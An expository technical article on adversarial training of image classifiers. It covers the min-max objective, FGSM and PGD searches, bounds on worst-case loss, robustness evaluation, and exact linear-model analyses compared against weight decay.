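# Estimating the worst-case loss in adversarial training, and what it costs in clean accuracy

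## The training objective and the approximations behind it

Adversarial training is a way of training a classifier, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its input do not change its answer. Before each weight update, the training procedure searches for a harmful change to every input in the batch, and the update then lowers the loss on the changed inputs. The method is meant to counter adversarial examples, which are points close to a correctly classified input that the model puts in a different class.

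The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, defines "close" as the largest change the adversary may make. It is meaningful only together with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm ($\ell_\infty$) is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean norm ($\ell_2$) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an adversary can use the whole budget on a few pixels or spread it across many.

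The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the maximum norm. An 8-bit image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the adversary may change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels in either direction. That allows up to $17^{3072}$ images around each photograph, roughly $10^{3780}$, which is far too many to check one by one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still uses this long-standing combination of dataset and $\epsilon$ for its main comparison.

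### From a curiosity to a min-max problem

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. For a given image, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Finding that change exactly is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser (box-constrained L-BFGS). Their results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show why testing with random noise misses the problem. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, but adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

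They also mixed adversarial examples into the training data, which helped a little, but the search was too slow for regular use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x)$ the vector of class scores that a network with weights $\theta$ computes, and $\ell$ the training loss. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss to first order. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and perturbed digits, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result overstates the network's robustness, because the test used the same attack as the training.

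The formulation that most later work starts from comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The inner maximisation searches for the allowed change to one input that most increases a fixed network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Mądry and colleagues traced this min-max idea to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s, and they acknowledged two papers from 2015 that had already applied it to adversarial training with one-step searches. They made the inner search more thorough by using projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the allowed region after each, and they showed that networks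 trained this way withstood a wide range of attacks.

### What the objective stands in for

A loss value is of no interest to someone who has to deploy the classifier. The quantity that matters is the expected worst-case error rate,

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_k f_\theta(x+\delta)_k \ne y\} \Big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The maximum of an indicator is 1 as soon as a single allowed perturbation causes an error, so $R(\theta)$ is the share of inputs that have at least one bad point within the budget. Since $\delta = 0$ is always allowed, inputs that the model gets wrong without any help from an adversary count too.

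Training cannot minimize $R(\theta)$ directly because the error count has no useful gradient, the maximum is impractical to compute exactly, and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is unknown. Practitioners use a substitute for each, and the substitutes do not all err in the same direction.

**A surrogate loss for the error count.** A tiny change to the weights almost never flips a prediction, so the gradient of the error count is zero nearly everywhere. Training therefore uses a differentiable surrogate, most often cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual justification, which is that the surrogate is an upper bound on the error count, so pushing it down also pushes the errors down. For cross-entropy in natural logarithms,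 the bound needs a factor of $1/\log 2$, which the paper omits. When the model errs, the correct class has probability at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and therefore $\mathbf{1}\{\text{error}\} \le \ell / \log 2$. This constant factor doesn't change which weights minimize the loss.

This inequality holds at every perturbed input, so it also holds for the maxima on both sides:

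$$\max_{\delta} \mathbf{1}\{\text{error at } x+\delta\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\log 2} \max_{\delta} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$

A model whose true average worst-case loss was 0.1 would thus have a worst-case error rate of at most 14.4%. Above a loss of 0.69, the bound is useless because it allows an error rate of 100%, and a uniform guess over ten classes has a loss of 2.30. Robey and colleagues point out that the perturbation with the highest surrogate loss need not cause an error, even when some other allowed perturbation does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection. The bound is valid for judging a model once the exact maximum loss is known, but it is a weaker guide to finding errors.

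*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding the true maximum is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for networks in general. PGD and related methods instead return some perturbation $\hat\delta$ within the budget, and the loss at $\hat\delta$ is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A search can likewise prove that an input is vulnerable by finding one misclassified point within the budget, but failing to find one does not prove that the input is robust.

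The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show how loose the lower bound can be. With only the search effort changing, their trained network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

A relaxation instead bounds the maximum from above. It replaces the set of outputs that the adversary can reach with a larger set that is easier to handle, and the maximum over the larger set is at least as high. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes verification methods as procedures that look for upper bounds on the worst-case loss. If the relaxation is loose, the bound can be high even around an input where no adversarial example exists.

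Training replaces the expected loss over the data distribution with an average over $n$ labelled images. If the weights are fixed before the sample is drawn, this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, subject to sampling error. For example, an accuracy near 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Training loss tends to underestimate the expected loss because the weights have been fitted to the training images, and the lowest loss attainable on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest attainable on the distribution. In adversarial training, this bias can become severe late in a run, when robust accuracy on test images falls while the robust training loss keeps improving, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

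Putting the substitutes together gives the number that a training script actually logs,

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\hat\delta_i), y_i).$$

The surrogate raises the training loss relative to the worst-case error rate, while the incomplete search and the fitting lower it. The training loss is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on $R(\theta)$, even after rescaling. Gao and colleagues distinguish the loss under a given attack from the worst-case loss, though they call the former the "surrogate loss", which can be confusing. They prove that for very wide networks, training brings this loss close to the best worst-case loss attainable near the starting weights. The theorem applies only to the loss under the attack used in training, and a stronger attack may find a higher loss.

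Firm conclusions about $R(\theta)$ come from separate calculations on the trained model. The fraction of fresh test images on which a search finds an error is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate for those images, and the fraction that a relaxation fails to certify as robust is an upper bound.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and their pitfalls

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. Because the attack is a search that can miss perturbations that cause errors, robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the true worst case.

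*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a closely related architecture. Robust accuracy also depends a good deal on the norm. The 20 models for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 average 76.36% robust accuracy, more because the adversary is weaker than because the training is better.

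Some models look robust only because following the input gradient does not lead to the adversarial inputs that exist. This is called gradient masking. Gowal and colleagues found a severe case with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently from the rest. One large network had 71.08% accuracy against twenty-step PGD but only 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

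The common safeguard is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no user tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, queries only the model's outputs and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy dropped by more than ten points.

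AutoAttack is still a search, so its figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, one entry has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adapted attack, which puts it behind a model with 73.71%. Bunzel, going by the AutoAttack column, names the 75.28% entry the most robust model on this benchmark.

### One training iteration

The weight update also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared norm of the weights to the loss, with coefficient $\lambda$.

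The listing below shows one iteration. The values in brackets are from Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline, and each line marked CHOICE is a decision for whoever runs the training.

```
# CHOICE: norm and budget            [maximum norm, eps = 8/255]
draw a batch of labelled images (x, y)          [128 images]
crop and flip them at random

# inner maximisation: theta stays fixed
for each (x, y) in the batch:
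    delta = random point within the budget
    repeat K times:                  # CHOICE: search method, number
                                     # of steps K and step size alpha
                                     #   [PGD, K = 10, alpha = 2/255]
        g = gradient of search_loss(f(x + delta), y)
            with respect to delta    # CHOICE: search loss
                                     #   [cross-entropy]
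        delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
        clip delta to [-eps, eps] and x + delta to [0, 1]
    treat delta as a constant from here on

# outer minimisation: delta stays fixed
L = batch average of train_loss      # CHOICE: perturbed inputs only,
                                     # or a mix with the clean ones
                                     #   [cross-entropy at x + delta]
theta = theta - lr * (gradient of L with respect to theta
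                      + lambda * theta)
                                     # CHOICE: weight decay
                                     #   [lambda = 0.0005]

# every so often, outside the iteration:
measure robust accuracy on held-out images
keep the best weights so far         # CHOICE: attack, stopping rule
                                     #   [PGD, 40 steps]
```

The search reduces to FGSM when K = 1, alpha = eps and delta starts at 0. With K = 10, each update takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training, which is the main reason people keep returning to single-step methods.

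Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer network ten times with the bracketed values, adding momentum to the weight update and running for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Across runs, clean accuracy was 84.85% ± 1.20 points, and robust accuracy was 50.80% ± 0.23 points under a set of attacks that included the two PGD versions from AutoAttack.

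## Linear models, where the worst case can be computed exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, a short formula gives the exact result of the inner maximisation. The linear case therefore shows how adversarial training changes the weights when the worst case is computed without error, and researchers can test attack code against the formula.

### The dual-norm formula

A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x + b$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. For a label $y \in \{-1, +1\}$, the margin $m = y(w^\top x + b)$ is negative when the prediction is wrong. The loss is a decreasing function of the margin, $\varphi(m)$, usually the logistic loss $\varphi(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is cross-entropy for two classes. Other choices are the exponential loss $e^{-m}$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-m)$.

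A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w^\top\delta$, whatever the input is. Since $\varphi$ is decreasing, the highest loss occurs at the lowest margin, so the adversary only has to make $y\,w^\top\delta$ as negative as the budget allows. The lowest possible value is $-\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the weights, written $\|w\|_*$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \varphi\big(y(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)\big) = \varphi\big(m - \epsilon\|w\|_*\big), \qquad \|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w^\top\delta.$$

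With a max-norm budget, the adversary can choose each coordinate separately. Coordinate $j$ lowers the margin most when $\delta_j = -\epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)$, which reduces it by $\epsilon|w_j|$, so the total drop is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With a Euclidean budget, the best perturbation points straight at the decision boundary, $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\, w/\|w\|_2$, and lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other perturbation of that length does better. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) uses Hölder's inequality to cover every $\ell_p$ budget at once. The drop is $\epsilon\|w\|_q$, where $\ell_q$ is the dual norm, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

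The input gradient of the loss is a negative number times $y\,w$, so FGSM steps directly to the max-norm solution and is therefore exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. They also used the linear case to explain why small changes do so much damage. If $n$ weights have average size $a$, the attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon a n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of those perturbed by FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

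### A worked example that doubles as a unit test

Take $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $x = (1, 0.5, -1)$, $y = +1$ and $b = 0$. The margin is $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 1.0$, and the logistic loss is 0.313. With a max-norm budget of 0.1, the worst-case perturbation is $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1)$. The absolute weights sum to 3.5, so this perturbation lowers the margin by 0.35, to 0.65, and raises the loss to 0.420.

Anyone who writes or borrows attack code should test it on this model before using it on a network. The table gives the expected values for both labels.

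| Budget | Margin, $y=+1$ | Loss, $y=+1$ | Margin, $y=-1$ | Loss, $y=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.313 | −1.000 | 1.313 |
| Max norm, 0.1 | 0.650 | 0.420 | −1.350 | 1.581 |
| Euclidean, 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.380 | −1.229 | 1.486 |

FGSM should match the max-norm row to rounding error, and so should PGD if it takes enough steps. Each PGD step moves every coordinate by $\alpha$ towards the same corner of the box of allowed perturbations, so PGD needs at most $2\epsilon/\alpha$ steps from any starting point. The baseline of Gowal and colleagues uses $\alpha = \epsilon/4$, which requires at most eight steps, and it takes ten. Euclidean PGD gives the exact answer if it starts from $\delta = 0$, but only converges towards it from a random start.

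A loss above the tabulated value means the attack has exceeded the budget. A loss below it is probably caused by a wrong sign, too few steps or a budget in the wrong units. Clipping to the pixel range has to be off, because the third input is $-1$. If the code clips to $[0, 1]$, that input becomes 0 and the margin rises to 1.2, so the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it.

The test needs both labels because a mistake can affect only one of them. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for adversarial logistic regression multiplies the norm by $y$. This is correct for $y = +1$, but for $y = -1$ it gives a loss of 1.070 in this example, which is below even the clean loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the problem to a missing label in the gradient.

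Passing the test shows that the signs, the step and the projection are correct, but it gives little evidence of how strong the attack is on a network, where the gradient changes from point to point.

### The first-order estimate

For a loss without a closed form, a first-order expansion around the clean input gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;\approx\; \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\|_*.$$

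With a small budget, adversarial training therefore behaves much like ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. In the example, the gradient is $-0.269\,w$, and its dual norm is 0.941. The estimated worst-case loss is $0.313 + 0.094 = 0.407$, slightly below the exact value of 0.420.

For a linear model with logistic loss, the estimate is never too high, because the loss is convex in the margin and a tangent to a convex curve lies below it. The gap grows quickly with the budget. At $\epsilon = 0.4$, the exact loss is 0.913 but the estimate is only 0.690. The adversary can already change the prediction at a budget of $1/3.5 \approx 0.286$. A network's loss is generally not convex in its input, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

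Galloway and colleagues expand the probability of the correct class, $p_y$, instead of the loss. They describe adversarial training as resembling training on the clean image with $p_y$ reduced by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x p_y\|_*$ (they use the Euclidean norm). This version gives 0.412 for the max-norm example, a little closer to the exact value.

### Inside the loss or outside it

The dual-norm formula makes adversarial training look like weight decay, since both discourage large weights. The difference is where the norm appears:

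$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi\big(m_i - \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)}_{\text{adversarial training}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(m_i) + \lambda\|w\|}_{\text{training with a norm penalty}}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the adversarial term can fade once the model makes confident predictions. Differentiating the logistic loss shows that an example whose worst-case margin is $m'$ pushes the norm down with strength $\epsilon/(1 + e^{m'})$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, this strength is 0.034 when $m' = 0.65$ and 0.0007 when $m' = 5$, and it approaches 0.1 for a badly misclassified point. An $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ pushes with strength 0.1 whatever the margin. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared Euclidean norm, doesn't fade with confidence either, because its pull is proportional to the weights.

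Doubling $w$ in the example raises the clean margin to 2.0 and the worst-case margin to 1.3, and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.241, although the decision boundary has not moved and the model is no more robust than before. Multiplying $w$ by ten lowers the worst-case loss to 0.0015, and it keeps falling as the multiple grows, so no finite multiple minimises it. If training instead minimises the clean loss plus $0.1\|w\|_1$, the best multiple of $w$ is 0.62.

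Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved when this happens for a whole training set and a boundary through the origin. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin, in the adversary's norm, with which such a boundary can classify every training point correctly. If $\epsilon < \gamma$, the data are robustly separable, and the adversarial loss can come arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it, so adversarial training alone does not bound the weights. If $\epsilon > \gamma$, the adversarial loss has exactly one finite minimiser, which also minimises the clean loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_*$ for some $\lambda > 0$.

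Their proof is for the exponential loss. Since $e^{-(m - \epsilon\|w\|_*)} = e^{\epsilon\|w\|_*}e^{-m}$, every example's loss grows by the same factor. The logarithm of the adversarial loss is therefore the logarithm of the clean loss plus $\epsilon\|w\|_*$. Setting its gradient to zero gives a penalty weight of $\lambda = \epsilon \times$ (clean loss at the solution), so the equivalent penalty is smaller when the model fits better. With logistic loss, the margin shift also changes the examples' relative weights, so the equivalence is no longer exact.

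The formula also explains why $\epsilon$ is a poor guide to $\lambda$. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.25$. When they put an $\ell_1$ penalty on the first layer of a similar network, a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, and the training error stayed above 5%.

### Is weight decay the better defence?

Galloway and colleagues argued that it is. Their analysis starts from the signed Euclidean distance $d(x)$ between an input and the decision boundary, which turns the margin into $\|w\|_2\, y\, d(x)$. Under a Euclidean attack, the loss is

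$$\varphi\big(\|w\|_2\,(y\,d(x) - \epsilon)\big).$$

Adversarial training moves every point a distance $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, whereas weight decay shrinks $\|w\|_2$, which makes the loss change more gradually with distance. They concluded that weight decay is "the more sound instrument" because strong decay only flattens the loss, while a large $\epsilon$ puts all the data on the wrong side and makes training unstable.

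This can be tested with their own experiments, in which they trained logistic regression on the same 3-versus-7 task and attacked it with FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$. FGSM finds the exact worst case for this model, so the accuracies under attack are the true worst-case accuracies on the test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 98.4% | 1% |
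| $\ell_2$ decay, $\lambda = 0.05$, weights initialised from the class means | 96% | 41% |
| $\ell_2$ decay, $\lambda = 3.25$ | 96% | 36% |
| $\ell_1$ decay, $\lambda = 3.25$ | 96% | 57% |
| $\ell_1$ decay, $\lambda = 32$ | not reported | 75% |
| FGSM training, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | 96% | 71% |

At about the same clean accuracy, adversarial training scores 30 points higher than the better $\ell_2$ model under the attack used in its training. The $\ell_1$ penalty comes closer, as expected, because the $\ell_1$ norm is the dual of the max norm that limits the attack. With $\lambda = 32$ it even does better than FGSM training, but without a clean accuracy for that model, we can't tell how much clean accuracy it loses.

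The models rank differently under another attack. Galloway and colleagues set a few pixels to 1 at the positions of the largest and smallest weights, which a max-norm budget of 0.25 would not allow. The FGSM-trained model was soon only guessing, while the model with $\ell_2$ decay held up reasonably well against both attacks. This is good evidence that robustness in one norm need not carry over to another, and that $\ell_2$ decay can be a sensible hedge if the attack is unknown. It does not show that weight decay is better when the budget and norm are fixed.

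The argument from instability is weaker. The adversarial loss of a linear model is convex in the weights, and zero weights always give a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. An excessive budget therefore pushes the weights towards zero, giving a model that ignores its input. Galloway and colleagues report that training failed at $\epsilon = 0.5$. In the maximum norm, a budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing. Training with weight decay would go smoothly, but the resulting model would be no more robust.

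### Which norm to penalise

Adversarial training and a norm penalty can also work together. The dual norm is the natural candidate for the penalty because it sets the size of the worst-case drop in the margin. Limiting a different norm controls that drop only loosely. For example, $\|w\|_1$ can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the Euclidean norm, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

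Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated how much the choice matters. They studied linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs, with labels from a linear rule, in the limit where the number of training examples $n$ and the number of inputs $d$ both grow while $n/d$ stays fixed. In this limit they could calculate the test errors exactly, where earlier theory gave only bounds. They split the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, the share of points the model classifies correctly until the adversary moves them.

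Under max-norm attacks, with the penalty strength $\lambda$ tuned separately for each penalty, $\ell_1$ beat $\ell_2$ when the attack budget was large and data were scarce. The gain came from the boundary error, which went to zero under the $\ell_1$ penalty as $n/d$ shrank, but not under the $\ell_2$ penalty. At $n = d$, the best exponent $r$ in the penalty $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|^r$ fell smoothly from 2 without an attack to 1 under strong attacks, so an exponent between 1 and 2 worked best at moderate budgets.

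These results depend on the data. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) derived bounds that account for sparsity under max-norm attacks. When the true rule uses only a few inputs, $\ell_1$ has the better bound, although if the inputs are also sparse, this advantage appears only when $\epsilon$ is above zero. When the rule uses all the inputs but each example has only a few nonzero values, $\ell_2$ has the better bound even under attack. Their simulations also found no advantage for $\ell_1$-type solutions in some settings of this kind. An $\ell_1$ penalty is therefore worth trying when the max-norm budget is large and there are few examples, but choosing the dual norm still requires checking robust accuracy on held-out data.

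### The solution that gradient descent selects

When the data are robustly separable and training uses no penalty, the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. Many directions would bring the loss to zero, and an algorithm's tendency to converge to a particular one is called its implicit bias.

Li and colleagues identified the direction for gradient descent. It is the one with the largest worst-case margin per unit of Euclidean length:

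$$u(\epsilon) = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\; \min_i \big(y_i\, w^\top x_i - \epsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

With a Euclidean budget, $\|w\|_* = \|w\|_2 = 1$, so the adversarial term is constant and adversarial training converges to the same direction as clean training, but faster. Li and colleagues proved that its error in direction after $T$ steps shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the budget is set close to $\gamma$ in a way that depends on $T$, compared with $1/\log T$ for clean training. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) similarly concluded that adversarial training needs only polynomially many gradient steps to achieve a large margin, while clean training may need exponentially many.

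With a max-norm budget, adversarial training changes the direction of the solution. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives an example with two points, $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, both labelled $+1$, and a budget of 0.25. Clean training tends towards the direction $(0.894, 0.447)$, which has a clean margin of 0.559 but a worst-case margin of 0.224. Adversarial training tends towards $(1, 0)$, which has a worst-case margin of 0.25. The adversary can reduce the second coordinate of the first point to zero, so the robust solution gives that coordinate no weight.

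Li and colleagues needed step sizes that shrink exponentially with the dimension, far smaller than those used in practice. Feng and Paudice removed this restriction for max-norm logistic regression. They proved that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same robust direction, and that the distance to it after $t$ steps is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$. On the two-point dataset, this rate is exact in the limit. Convergence at this rate is very slow. If the distance equalled $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, it would be 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion, so the direction of a real run can still be far from the limit.

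The loss converges less reliably than the direction. In clean logistic regression on separable data, a large constant step can make the loss fluctuate at first, but it eventually falls steadily, and a well-chosen step reduces it to about $1/T^2$ after $T$ steps. Feng and Paudice showed that adversarial training has no such guarantee across datasets. For any $T$ above a threshold, they constructed a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. On the same data, the loss increases infinitely often.

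The construction is a single point with one large coordinate and a huge number of coordinates smaller than the budget. The weights on the small coordinates ought to be zero, but the gradient of $\|w\|_1$ has the same size however close a weight is to zero, so each step overshoots and the weights flip back and forth across zero. Their combined contribution to $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ outweighs the progress on the large coordinate. The number of coordinates grows as $16T^4$, which is 1.6 billion for $T = 100$, so the construction shows what can happen in the worst case more than what to expect on ordinary data. On any fixed robustly separable dataset, the loss still goes to zero at a rate of about $1/t$.

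The optimiser and the parametrisation also affect the direction. Tsilivis and colleagues showed that coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, leads to the robust solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Gradient descent has a similar tendency if each weight is written as a difference of two squares, $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, even though the model can still represent the same functions. In simulations with dense data, these two methods and plain gradient descent generalised about equally well without an attack. Under max-norm training with few examples, the gap between robust training and test accuracy was over 20 points larger for plain gradient descent than for the other two. The differences disappear as $\epsilon$ approaches $\gamma$, where only one robust direction is left.

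### What does not carry over to deep networks

The closed form for the worst-case loss fails for a linear model with more than two classes, but the worst-case error is still easy to find. A perturbation can reduce the margin over a wrong class $k$ by at most $\epsilon\|w_y - w_k\|_*$, and the prediction is robust if every margin stays positive after this reduction. Cross-entropy, however, depends on all the margins together, and one perturbation usually cannot minimize every margin at once. Combining the separate worst cases therefore gives only an upper bound on the loss.

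The formula for the margin also no longer applies when the features are nonlinear. Tsilivis and colleagues note that even for a score $w^\top\phi(x)$ with a fixed feature map $\phi$, it is unclear how to compute the worst-case margin without further assumptions about $\phi$. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) derives a closed form for one such model, with random ReLU features, but only in the limit of very large dimensions. A ReLU unit is linear as long as its input keeps the same sign, and in that limit the few units whose inputs an adversary can push across zero have a negligible effect on the loss, which is not guaranteed for a trained deep network.

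The link between large margins and robustness also weakens. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) reviews proofs that training some shallow networks on clean, clustered data finds a robust solution, and proofs that in other settings gradient descent's tendency to maximise the margin leads to solutions with suboptimal robustness. Most known convergence rates are for linear classifiers.

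Experiments on networks confirm that the optimiser matters, but linear theory does not predict which one will work better. Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, on MNIST digits. In a network with one hidden layer and $\epsilon = 0.2$, both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on test images. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better.

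## Searching for the worst perturbation in a neural network

A linear model has the same input gradient everywhere, so a single step along the gradient's sign reaches the worst case. A network's gradient changes as the input moves, and a direction that raises the loss at the clean image can start to lower it well before the edge of the perturbation budget. PGD therefore takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The starting point, step size, and number of steps determine how far the logged training loss falls below the worst-case loss.

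### FGSM and PGD step by step

Both methods look for a perturbation of one input while the weights stay fixed:

1. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta$. FGSM starts from zero, PGD usually from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the network on $x+\delta$ and compute $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$.
3. Take a step of fixed length $\alpha$. With a max-norm budget, add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to $\delta$. With a Euclidean budget, add $\alpha\, g/\|g\|_2$.
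4. Project $\delta$ back into the budget. With the maximum norm, clip every coordinate to $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. With the Euclidean norm, shrink $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.
5. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid input range, which is $[0,1]$ for pixel values.
6. Go back to step 2 until the search has taken $K$ steps.

FGSM goes through the list once, with $\alpha = \epsilon$.

Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient, as in the linear case, because the loss is close to linear within a small enough box around the current point. The fixed step length also keeps the search moving where the model is confident and the gradient of the cross-entropy is tiny.

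With a max-norm budget, steps 4 and 5 together clip each pixel to an interval, which gives the nearest allowed image. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, handle a Euclidean budget by clipping to the pixel range first and then shrinking the perturbation, which always gives an allowed image but not necessarily the nearest one.

### A one-dimensional example

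Suppose the adversary can change a single number $d$ by at most 1, and the loss is

$$\ell(d) = 1 + d - 1.25\,d^2.$$

The clean loss is 1, and the gradient is $1 - 2.5d$. At $d=0$ the gradient is positive, so FGSM jumps to $d=1$, where the loss is only 0.75. The weight update would then train on a point that has a lower loss than the clean input. PGD with steps of 0.2 moves to 0.2 and then to 0.4, where the gradient is zero and the loss reaches its maximum of 1.2. The first-order estimate from the linear case overestimates this maximum as 2.

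Other step sizes do less well, even with ten steps:

| Step size | Steps | Final $d$ | Final loss | Highest loss visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.188 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.188 | 1.188 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.4 | 1.200 | 1.200 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.150 | 1.150 |

Steps of 0.5 and 0.25 jump back and forth across the maximum, and steps of 0.02 are too small to reach it before the search ends. With steps of 0.5, the search ends where it began. Returning the best point visited instead of the last one avoids this with almost no extra computation.

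### Choosing the step size

As in the linear case, the $K$ steps of size $\alpha$ must together be long enough to reach the edge of the budget. A search from the clean image needs $K\alpha \ge \epsilon$, and one from a random start can need a total step length of as much as $2\epsilon$.

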